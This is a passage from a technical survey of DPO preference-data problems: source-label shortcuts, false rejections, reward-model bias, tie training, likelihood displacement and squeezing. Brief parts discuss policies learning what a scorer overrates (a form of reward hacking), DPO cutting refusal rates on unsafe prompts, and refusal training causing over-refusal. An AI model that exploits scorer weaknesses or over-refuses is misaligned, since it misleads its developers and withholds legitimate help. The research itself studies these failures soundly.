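If 70% of the larger model's answers use bullet points and 30% of the smaller model's do, guessing from bullet points which answer came from the larger model is right 70% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. With many models, bullet points appear sometimes in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one, so their effect tends to cancel unless better models really do use them more.

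The actual differences were large. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, while the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs in the original data. For two combinations of OLMo 2 models, lengths were nearly balanced, but results were still poor. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier given only the formatting of the answers distinguished the two models well in one combination and perfectly in another. During training, the policy ranked far more pairs correctly than with the original data, but its benchmark scores did not improve accordingly.

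Drawing answers from nine models and ranking those models by benchmark results improved the average score for three of the four models tested. For Gemma2-2B, the gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The judge-labelled data was still clearly better, so using answers from a variety of models solves only part of the problem.

This is the same weakness as in the case of A′, the good answer that no demonstrator writes. Each round of SPIN also has two fixed authors, the demonstrator and the current model, so the formula applies there too. Sampling the rejected answer from the policy doesn't remove the shortcut, because the label still depends on who wrote the answer. New rounds help SPIN because a feature can no longer be used to tell the two authors apart once the policy has copied it.

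Curci and colleagues and Geng and colleagues trained different models, so the cause of their disagreement remains open. The success with Tülu 3 shows that rejected answers don't have to be on-policy, but not that any pair of larger and smaller models will work.

### Refusals that the model would not write

Distribution shift in the chosen answers can do harm even when the rejected answers are on-policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Index SLM Technical Report*, from the training of a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video company. They wanted the model to refuse dangerous requests and compared two kinds of pairs. The first used a human-written refusal as the chosen answer and the supervised model's own response as the rejected one. In the second, the chosen answer was what the supervised model wrote when instructed to refuse.

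The human-written refusals had high perplexity under the supervised model. Training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, but training on the self-generated refusals avoided both problems. The report gives no figures for either effect.

The wording of the refusals may matter as much as their perplexity. The human-written refusal to a question about how to create a computer virus apologises and invites another question, without mentioning viruses. It would fit any prompt, so a model that learns it could easily use it on harmless ones. The self-generated refusal names the request it declines. Rewriting the human refusals to name the request, while keeping their unfamiliar style, would separate the effect of wording from that of perplexity.

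## How often the rejected response is not worse

A false rejection is a rejected response that is at least as good as the chosen one. Source labels produce one whenever the model's own sample matches or beats the demonstration, and score labels do so whenever the scorer ranks a pair wrongly or prefers one of two equally good responses.

Random mistakes do limited damage. If a developer reversed 30% of labels at random, the better answer would still be the chosen one in 70% of pairs, and its optimal implicit reward would still be higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Mistakes that always favour the same style do more damage, because they push the model towards that style and more data doesn't average them out.

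### Correct answers rejected because of their source

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured false rejections in preference data whose rejected responses came from a model that could already answer many of the questions. They continued pretraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about the 265 articles in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. They then built 52,582 preference pairs from questions about the same articles. The chosen response was a reference answer prepared from the texts, and the rejected one was the model's own answer, generated without the article in the prompt.

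GPT-5 mini, acting as judge with access to the source article, rated about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct. In one pair, the question is how the last man on Earth responds to the Chrysler Building. Both responses pick option C, that the building's grandeur seems hollow without living people, after 76 words of reasoning in the chosen response and 116 in the rejected one.

The measured rate depends heavily on whether the judge can see the article. Without it, GPT-5 mini accepted about 89% of the rejected answers to the multiple-choice questions, because it missed errors about motive and cause that can only be found by reading the article. No person checked the judgements made with the article or those made without it.

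The second test, AToKE, covers 8,819 facts that changed over time. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United until 1974 and then for Arsenal, and the model has to name the right club for a given period. On this test, 85% of the rejected answers were correct.

Ordinary DPO made the model worse on both tests. With the learning rate from the original DPO paper, accuracy on QuALITY fell from 56.21% to 52.77%, even at the best checkpoint. The AToKE score fell from 0.885 to 0.738. When Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the pairs that differed only in style, the scores rose to 59.17% and 0.982.

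The QuALITY comparison is less dramatic at equal learning rates. The table gives accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Learning rate | Ordinary DPO, best | Ordinary DPO, end | Style-only pairs reversed, best | Style-only pairs reversed, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 52.77 | 47.01 | 56.61 | 50.56 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.01 | 54.64 | 59.17 | 57.98 |
| $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.53 | 56.27 | 58.01 | 57.22 |

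Much of the original loss came from a learning rate that was too high, which hurt both methods. But even after tuning, ordinary DPO only matched the starting model, and reversal beat ordinary DPO at every setting. The best configuration averaged 58.55% over three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.75, so its gain on QuALITY is real, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Cancelling the style signal

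Reversing a pair trains the model to prefer its own correct answer to the reference answer. The two answers agree on the facts, so the reversed pair mainly teaches the opposite style preference. Yamamoto and Kawahara give the reversed pairs just enough weight to cancel the style preference that the other pairs teach.

Their example has five pairs. In two of them the rejected answer is wrong, and in the other three it is correct and differs only in style. Suppose every pair pushes the model one unit towards the style of the reference answers, and each of the two pairs with a wrong answer also pushes it one unit towards the right facts. Ordinary DPO then moves the model five units towards that style and two towards the right facts. Reversing the three style-only pairs with weight $w$ changes the total push towards the style to $2 - 3w$, which is zero at $w = 2/3$, and leaves the push towards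 the facts at two.

In general, if a share $p$ of the rejected answers is wrong, the style terms cancel when

$$p - w(1-p) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

On QuALITY $p$ is about 0.33, which gives a weight of about 0.5. On AToKE it is 0.148, which gives 0.17.

Deleting the false rejections didn't work. Yamamoto and Kawahara ran ordinary DPO with no filter and with two versions of the judge's filter, each at three learning rates. None of the nine runs beat the starting model by more than 0.58 points. The remaining pairs have the same style difference as the deleted ones, so the model still learns it.

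The cancellation is exact only at the first training step, and only if every pair has the same style difference. Style changed a great deal during training. On QuALITY, the average answer grew from 28 words to 200, and by the end of training 14% of answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The longer answers recall the story before choosing an option, which could improve accuracy. Prompting the starting model to recall the story first would test this.

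AToKE provides better evidence, since length can't explain all the gains there. Yamamoto and Kawahara repeated the experiment on two more models, with one seed per model.

| Model | Correct answers among the rejected | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Style-only pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 26.6% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

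Gemma's answers averaged 10 words both before training and after the reversal, yet its score rose by 0.232. Ordinary DPO did little harm to Gemma, which had the fewest false rejections, although its rejected answers were longer than the chosen ones in every pair. Qwen's score fell more than twice as much as Llama's at nearly the same rate of false rejections, so the rate doesn't fully explain the harm. Qwen's rejected answers were longer in 92% of pairs and Llama's in 57%, which may explain part of the difference.

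### How common the problem is elsewhere

The rates on QuALITY and AToKE are high because the model had just studied the material. For open-ended tasks, a model's win rate against the demonstrations gives a rough estimate of how often the rejections are false. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to compare summaries from a supervised Pythia-1B with human-written ones. The judge preferred the model's summary 25.6% of the time, so about a quarter of source-labelled pairs built from such summaries would be false rejections.

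The estimate rises as the policy improves. After DPO, the estimate for the same model rose to 38.8%, and the best Pythia 2.8B policy in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* won 60.8% of its comparisons with human summaries. If a developer rejected that policy's samples in favour of the human summaries, most of the labels would be wrong. False rejections in SPIN should therefore become more common with each successful round.

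### Errors in score labels

Score labels don't have this ceiling, but they are only as accurate as the scorer. Reported accuracy varies widely with the difficulty of the test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the best reward models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, an older test with artefacts such as GPT-4 labels treated as correct. On RM-Bench, which avoids some of these biases, the best model reached 70.1% overall and 56.1% on the hard subset. On JudgeBench, the best reward model reached 64.3%. Guessing gives 50% on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

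These figures date from May 2025, and newer models probably do better. Later tests are also harder. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes most of them as a choice between one good answer and three rejected ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In *RMGAP*, the strongest reward model picked the best of four answers 49% of the time.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark is a good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several samples. High accuracy was necessary for good results in reinforcement learning but didn't guarantee them. The paper therefore recommends adapting a top-ranked reward model's training recipe to one's own system instead of just downloading the model.

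Reward models make some of their errors on near-ties. If two answers differ by 0.2 points, there is a 45% chance that a judge will prefer the lower scorer, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. DPO still treats the pair like any other. Other errors come from bias, since judges tend to favour longer answers, heavy formatting and, as Curci and colleagues note, text that resembles their own.

### What selecting extremes does to the errors

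Sampling more answers and keeping only the extremes makes the labels more accurate, but it also selects answers that the scorer misjudges. A simple model shows both effects. Suppose that the quality and the score of a model's answers to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The scorer then ranks two random answers wrongly with probability

$$\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

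If a scorer's ratings and the true quality of answers are jointly normal with correlation $\rho = 0.6$, the scorer misorders 29.5% of random pairs, close to the lowest error rate on RM-Bench. The answers it rates best and worst out of several are further apart than a random pair, so it misorders them less often.

The highest score is high partly because the answer is good and partly because the scorer overrates it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true quality, error accounts on average for $1-\rho^2$ of the highest score's distance above the mean, or 64% at $\rho = 0.6$. This share stays the same as the number of samples grows, but the distance increases, so the average error does too.

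| Samples per prompt | Best and worst in the wrong order | Overrating of the top answer, in standard deviations of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.74 |
| 16 | 4% | 1.13 |
| 200 | 0.3% | 1.76 |

By the last row almost every label is correct, but the chosen answers contain far more of whatever the scorer overrates. The policy has little to learn from this if the scorer overrates something different on every prompt, but if it overrates length or confident wording throughout, the policy learns that from nearly every pair. Real scorers can be worse than this model because a few answers may exploit a weakness and score far too high, and large samples are more likely to contain one. Xiao and colleagues found harm at the opposite extreme, among the lowest-scoring answers.

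### Why one author removes only part of the bias

When one model writes both answers, they don't differ in house style. A feature helps predict the label only if chosen and rejected answers have it at different rates, according to the formula of Curci and colleagues.

If a coin flip decides which answer is labeled chosen, a feature such as bullet points is equally common in chosen and rejected answers, and guessing the label from it is right half the time. A scorer that favors the feature can make it more common in chosen answers. Suppose the model uses bullet points in half its answers, and that between equally good answers the scorer picks the bulleted one 70% of the time. Half of all random pairs contain one answer with bullet points and one without. The chosen answer then has bullet points in 60% of all pairs and the rejected one in 40%, so guessing the label from bullet points is right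 60% of the time.

This shortcut is weaker than the 70% one in the earlier example with two fixed authors, but it grows with the number of samples, and iterative DPO repeats it in every round. To remove it, a developer has to change the scorer or limit what the scorer can reward during selection, because changing the author of the answers won't remove it.

### Thresholds, length limits and pessimistic scorers

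Requiring a minimum score gap removes pairs with nearly equal scores, but it doesn't correct a large bias in the scorer and can even favour pairs affected by one. For example, if a scorer adds 2 points for bullet points, two equally good answers pass the threshold of 1.73 that Khaki and colleagues used when only one of the answers has bullet points.

The maximum length ratio of 1.5 used for LLM-jp-4 directly addresses length bias. Liu and colleagues also instructed the judge not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning. How much data a length limit removes depends on the dataset. The same limit would probably have removed most of the rejected answers on QuALITY, which were on average 2.2 to 3.5 times as long as the chosen ones.

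SamPO corrects for length inside the loss instead. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms. SamPO counts the tokens in the shorter answer, samples that many positions at random from each answer, and sums only those terms. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments, it reached 57.32% on QuALITY, 1.1 points above the starting model and 1.9 below the reversal method. Length therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the damage from source labels, although differences this small could be due to the random seed.

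Training a pessimistic reward model lowers the scores of overrated answers of any kind. Xu and colleagues start with an ordinary reward model. They repeatedly sample up to 128 answers to a prompt, find the one with the highest score, and lower that score relative to the score of a typical answer from the supervised model. A second term in the loss keeps the model accurate on the original human comparisons, so only answers that those comparisons support keep their high scores.

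With 64 samples per prompt, picking the top-scoring summary won 32.0% of comparisons with human summaries under the ordinary reward model and 39.2% under the pessimistic one. The difference was far larger in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, where the win rates were 7.2% and 40.8%. But the ordinary model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so the penalty alone prevented nearly all of the damage. Xu and colleagues didn't use the pessimistic model to build DPO pairs. It picked better top answers, which suggests that it would improve the chosen responses. This is weaker evidence about the rejected ones, because the training only corrects scores that are too high.

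### Programs that check answers

The answer checks used in some versions of iterative DPO avoid length and style bias. They wrongly reject a response mainly when its correct answer is in an unexpected format. For code, the check runs the program on a set of tests, so it misses faults that appear only in cases the tests don't cover. These faults put bad responses on the chosen side, as does faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

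Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, check the reasoning as well. Their verifier gives each solution six error scores and combines them into a weighted total. The final answer counts for 25%, logical consistency for 20%, and algebra and arithmetic for 15%. The remaining 40% depends on how closely the steps match a reference solution in content, completeness and order. The rejected responses are confident, nearly correct solutions with structural or logical flaws.

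Lu and colleagues report that this improved models of about 1.5 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with DPO on randomly selected pairs. However, part of the verifier has the same weakness as source labels. It compares a solution's steps with the reference, and a valid proof by an unusual method has missing, extra or reordered steps, so the verifier may select it as flawed. A developer who uses such a score could guard against this by rejecting only solutions with a wrong final answer or a definite logical error.

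### Training on ties

None of these remedies works for a style bias that nobody has thought to filter. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) introduced tie training, which aims to reduce such biases without anyone having to identify them. The paper gives two reasons why DPO comes to rely on features that don't affect quality. One is that the chosen answers have more of the feature on average. The other is that the feature correlates with real quality, so training attributes part of the quality difference to it. Both are properties of the data's distribution, so a larger dataset of the same kind has the same problem.

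A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in style. The developer adds ties to the ordinary pairs and picks the chosen answer in each by a coin toss. If $m$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\right]$$

The expected loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at $m = 2$. When neither response is better, the label is random and the model can't predict it, so any preference based on style raises the expected loss.

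A tie therefore has no effect if the model already treats the two answers alike. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to choose among candidate ties. They train a model on the ordinary pairs, measure $m$ for every candidate, and then train again from the start with the ties for which $m$ is furthest from zero.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with artificial biases. In one task, the model recommends hotels, and seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, appear with the better hotel in the training data. In the other, it should prefer safe answers, which usually have more emojis in the training data. The tests reverse both patterns. In the hotel task, the model chose correctly 92.1% of the time after training with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In the emoji task, selecting the ties raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%.

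These effects are large, but the experimenters planted the biases, so they could construct exact ties. With real answers, someone has to decide that two are equally good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the original paper, its authors agree that the method is limited by the best judgement available for identifying ties. It can still reduce reliance on features that a quicker, cheaper judgement would reward.

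The false rejections in source-labelled data already provide many natural ties. Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that labelling these pairs at random would shrink the style preference learned from the remaining pairs without removing it, whereas reversing their labels can cancel it. But reversal, unlike random labelling, depends on the style difference being similar across pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara haven't compared the two methods.

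Another option is to change the loss to allow ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with existing comparison models that include ties. In Rao and Kupper's model, an answer with an advantage of $d$ in implicit reward wins with probability $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, loses with probability $\sigma(-d-\alpha)$, and otherwise ties. With $\alpha = 1$, two answers with equal implicit reward tie 46% of the time.

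In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs worsened the results of ordinary DPO but not those of the new losses. The new losses also outperformed DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. The harm to ordinary DPO does not necessarily contradict the case for tie training, because the tests measured different things. Moya and colleagues measured accuracy after a misleading pattern had reversed, whereas Chen and colleagues measured performance on the usual tasks, where a helpful shortcut may still work.

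### An audit of 200 pairs

A developer can estimate the rate of false rejections before training:

1. Draw 200 pairs at random, hide the labels and shuffle the order of the two answers.
2. Ask a person, or a judge model that played no part in the labelling, whether one answer is better or the two are equal. For factual questions, supply the source document.
3. If a model is the judge, show it each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.
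4. Reveal the labels and count the pairs in which the rejected answer was equal or better.

If the observed rate is $r$ in a sample of $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

If the rejected response is not worse in 60 of 200 sampled pairs, the estimated rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The margin hardly depends on the size of the full dataset. Halving it would require a sample of 800 pairs.

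The margin of error doesn't include the judge's mistakes. Suppose a check by hand shows that the judge detects 90% of false rejections and wrongly flags 10% of sound pairs. An observed rate of 30% then corresponds to a true rate of $(0.30-0.10)/(0.90-0.10) = 25\%$. The two QuALITY judgements differ by more than 20 points, which shows that such errors can be larger than the sampling error.

Next, the developer should test whether length alone predicts the label. This needs no judge, so it can cover the whole dataset. A useful comparison is the judge-labelled dataset of Curci and colleagues, where the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs and the median length difference was 64 characters. In their Qwen and Gemma pairs, the median difference was 510 to 723 characters. On QuALITY the *rejected* answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, which a model can exploit just as easily as a pattern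 of longer chosen answers.

Even if the longer response is usually the chosen one, that doesn't prove the labels are biased toward length, because longer answers are sometimes better. The pairs that the blind judge called equal are a better test of bias, since the longer response should be chosen only about half the time if the labels aren't biased. With 60 such pairs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so only a strong bias would be detectable.

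Balanced lengths don't rule out other shortcuts. A classifier that sees only formatting, like the one Curci and colleagues trained, can detect some of them. They kept all answers to a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by remembering prompts. This test works best when run separately for mathematics, code and conversation, because a feature that marks the chosen answer in one domain and the rejected answer in another can look harmless in the average, even though a model can learn both rules.

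## What training does to the probability of both answers

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. It can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Whether this is harmful depends on which other answers gain the lost probability.

### A lower loss with a less likely chosen answer

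In the earlier three-answer example, the supervised model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the training pairs have A, the best answer, as the chosen response and C, the poor one, as the rejected response. At $\beta = 1$, two very different policies have the same loss:

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| First possible result | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
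| Second possible result | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

In the second result, the log-probability of A falls by 0.69 and that of C by 2.71. The mediocre answer B, which appears in no pair, becomes the most likely answer.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the same pattern in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The log-probability fell by an average of 11.90 for the chosen answers and 26.35 for the rejected ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with these changes has a loss of only 0.21, although its chosen answer has become about 150,000 times less likely. For a 200-token answer, that is an average drop of about 6% in the probability of each token.

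A DPO step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, but both pushes change the same parameters. With $g_c$, $g_r$ and $w$ as in the DPO gradient, a small step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes the log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c) = \eta\beta w\left(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\right), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r) = \eta\beta w\left(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\right)$$

The change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's is $\eta\beta w\|g_c-g_r\|^2$. This is positive whenever the two gradients differ, so the margin grows. But the chosen answer becomes less likely whenever $g_c\cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. For example, if the gradients point the same way and $g_r$ is twice as long as $g_c$, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by one unit while the rejected answer's falls by two.

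### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss decreases. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, the model answers a single prompt with one word to say whether it agrees with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose.

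The cause is how a language model scores the next token. For each token $z$, it takes the dot product of its internal state, a vector $h$, and a vector $W_z$. Training on the first pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which changes the score of token $z$ in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$.

Suppose, for example, that these vectors had a single coordinate measuring how negative a word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The direction is then $1 - 2 = -1$, and the three scores change by +1, −1 and −2. The score for "No" falls less than the score for "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" is the only one that rises.

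For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of each answer, then

$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

This has the same form as the gradient condition above. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Edit distance, which measures how much two texts differ, did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs the rejected answer was often the longer one, because each extra token usually adds to $H_c\cdot H_r$.

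Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and used a judge model to mark refusals as preferred, with PairRM breaking ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on test prompts.

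Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. This suggests that training on ties is risky, because the model can memorise the random labels while lowering the probability of both answers.

In general instruction-following, DPO usually improves models, so Razin and colleagues think displacement there may often be benign.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second mechanism, which doesn't require the two answers to be similar. It comes from the softmax function, which turns token scores into probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ and $y$ the rejected token. A step of size $k$ that makes $y$ less likely changes the scores by

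$$\Delta z_y = -k(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = k\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

When training lowers a rejected token's score, the scores of all other tokens rise in proportion to their probability, so the most likely token gains the most. After the scores are converted to probabilities, less likely tokens can lose probability even though they aren't rejected in any pair. The rejected token's score also falls most when the token was already improbable.

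The table applies one step with $k = 1$ to invented probabilities for the word after "Most commuters travel by".

| Next word | Before | After rejecting "bus" | After rejecting "train" | After rejecting "ferry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 0.600 | 0.448 | 0.789 | 0.689 |
| train | 0.250 | 0.358 | 0.085 | 0.202 |
| taxi | 0.149 | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| ferry | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

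Rejecting "bus" spreads its probability over the other words. Rejecting "ferry" frees almost no probability, but "bus" still gains 0.089, nearly all of it from "train" and "taxi".

The example leaves out the upward push on the chosen answer's probability. Ren and Sutherland note that this push offsets squeezing where both answers have the same preceding text, but squeezing still dominates where the preceding texts differ.

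Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 5,000 stored pairs. During DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the chosen ones. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made this decline faster. The lost probability went to the most likely token at each position, and the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. A string of the most likely tokens isn't necessarily a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

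The weight $w$ in the DPO gradient shrinks as the two answers separate, which should limit the damage. In vision-language models, however, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that the weight often fails to suppress the gradient from easy rejected answers, even when their loss is already small.

### Which pairs are at risk

Displacement is mainly a risk for score-labelled pairs with a small score gap. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so they may be nearly identical, like the pairs of refusals. Requiring a minimum score gap removes many such pairs, although two answers can differ by a single digit and still have very different scores. SPIN begins with less similar pairs, but its samples come to resemble the demonstrations in later rounds. Samples that nearly match the demonstrations can still displace probability, although exact matches have no effect.

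Squeezing is mainly a risk for off-policy pairs, whose rejected answers contain tokens the current model rarely writes. Samples from the current model usually consist of likely tokens, and Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason on-policy DPO and SPIN work well. This protection against squeezing weakens within a round as the stored samples go out of date, and new samples restore it. But Ren and Sutherland warn that in iterative DPO and self-rewarding training, a model whose output distribution has already become too concentrated generates the next round's data.

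### SPIN's falling rewards on demonstrations

The SPACE and IRIS papers both plotted implicit rewards during the first round of SPIN. Wang and colleagues found that the reward on the demonstrations fell, but the reward on the model's samples fell faster, so the margin between them grew. Liao and colleagues saw the same pattern on the supervised Zephyr model. The reward on the demonstrations rose with the SPACE and IRIS losses, which have a separate term for the demonstrations.

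Wang and colleagues interpret the decline as a gradual loss of the ability to write good answers. The benchmark scores don't support this for the first round, when SPIN's average rose by 1.7 points in the IRIS experiments. Zephyr had already had supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset, so some of the decline may be a loss of memorised wording. The curves show that the exact text of the demonstrations became less likely, but not which answers became more likely instead.

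### Supporting the chosen answer

The most direct remedy is to add the supervised loss on the chosen answers, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. The push on the chosen answer then has weight $\beta w + \alpha$. *Rethinking DPO* points out that with the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the added term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's push, and that its share grows as $w$ shrinks. In the paper's one-pair example, values of $\alpha$ up to 0.1 didn't solve the problem, while $\alpha = 10$ moved the policy far from the reference model.

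In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the added term prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but refusals fell again with larger shares.

Filtering this strictly discards most of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs with small likelihood margins to test random changes to the model. A change counts as favourable if it makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the results of many such tests determine the update. Chen, Chen and colleagues report higher length-controlled win rates than existing direct methods on several model families.

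Keeping the chosen answers' probability steady doesn't protect all of the model's other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on financial questions with an added likelihood term and log-probabilities averaged per token. The implicit reward of the chosen answers stayed almost flat, and more than 96% of the margin came from lowering that of the rejected answers.

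Across eight training seeds, accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting details from filings, 3.52 points on writing tool calls and 30 points on sorting queries into five categories. The sorting task requires only a label, whereas most of the preference pairs favoured long analytical answers. Yuan didn't run a version without the likelihood term, so the experiment can't show which part of the loss caused the drops.

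### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

Bounded DPO, the method proposed in *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$, so driving the rejected answer to zero no longer minimises the loss by itself. For a single pair, a loss no higher than at the start requires $\pi_\theta(y_c)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r)$ to be at least $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$. Combining the two conditions gives

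$$\pi_\theta(y_c) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability. This guarantee doesn't extend to every pair in a dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises. The method also soon weakens its push against the rejected answer. At the same $\lambda$, less than 5% of the mixture comes from the policy once that answer's log-probability has fallen by 3. *Rethinking DPO* reports better results with this method than with existing alternatives.

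Gradient gating, by Mouiche and Bahi, reduces the push only when the rejected answer is already unlikely. It multiplies that answer's log-ratio by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.08 at $s = 0.05$.

The table shows changes in log-probability on Pythia-410M. IPO aims for a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed values. "Rejected answers in SFT" is Ren and Sutherland's remedy of first fine-tuning the model on both answers, so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely when DPO begins.

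| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Rejected answers in SFT, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gating protects unrelated answers best, but Cal-DPO provides most of the same protection without a gate. Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six epochs, while many DPO recipes use two, so plain DPO may do less damage in practice.

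Fine-tuning on the rejected answers first didn't help the chosen ones here, though it reduced the loss on unrelated answers. Ren and Sutherland had found a clear benefit with Qwen1.5-1.8B. After four epochs of DPO, their model's answers beat those from the usual procedure in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

Removing the push on rejected responses altogether could hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two parts of the DPO gradient and found that the rejected part affects behaviour on unfamiliar data late in training. This may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

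### Smaller steps before a new loss

Lowering the learning rate or using an earlier checkpoint doesn't require a new loss function. According to Ren and Sutherland's analysis, larger steps amplify every part of the squeezing effect. In the QuALITY experiments, lowering the learning rate was enough to stop ordinary DPO from reducing accuracy. In Yuan's experiment, most of the damage to the sorting task appeared while the margin was between 1 and 3, before it reached its final value of about 7.

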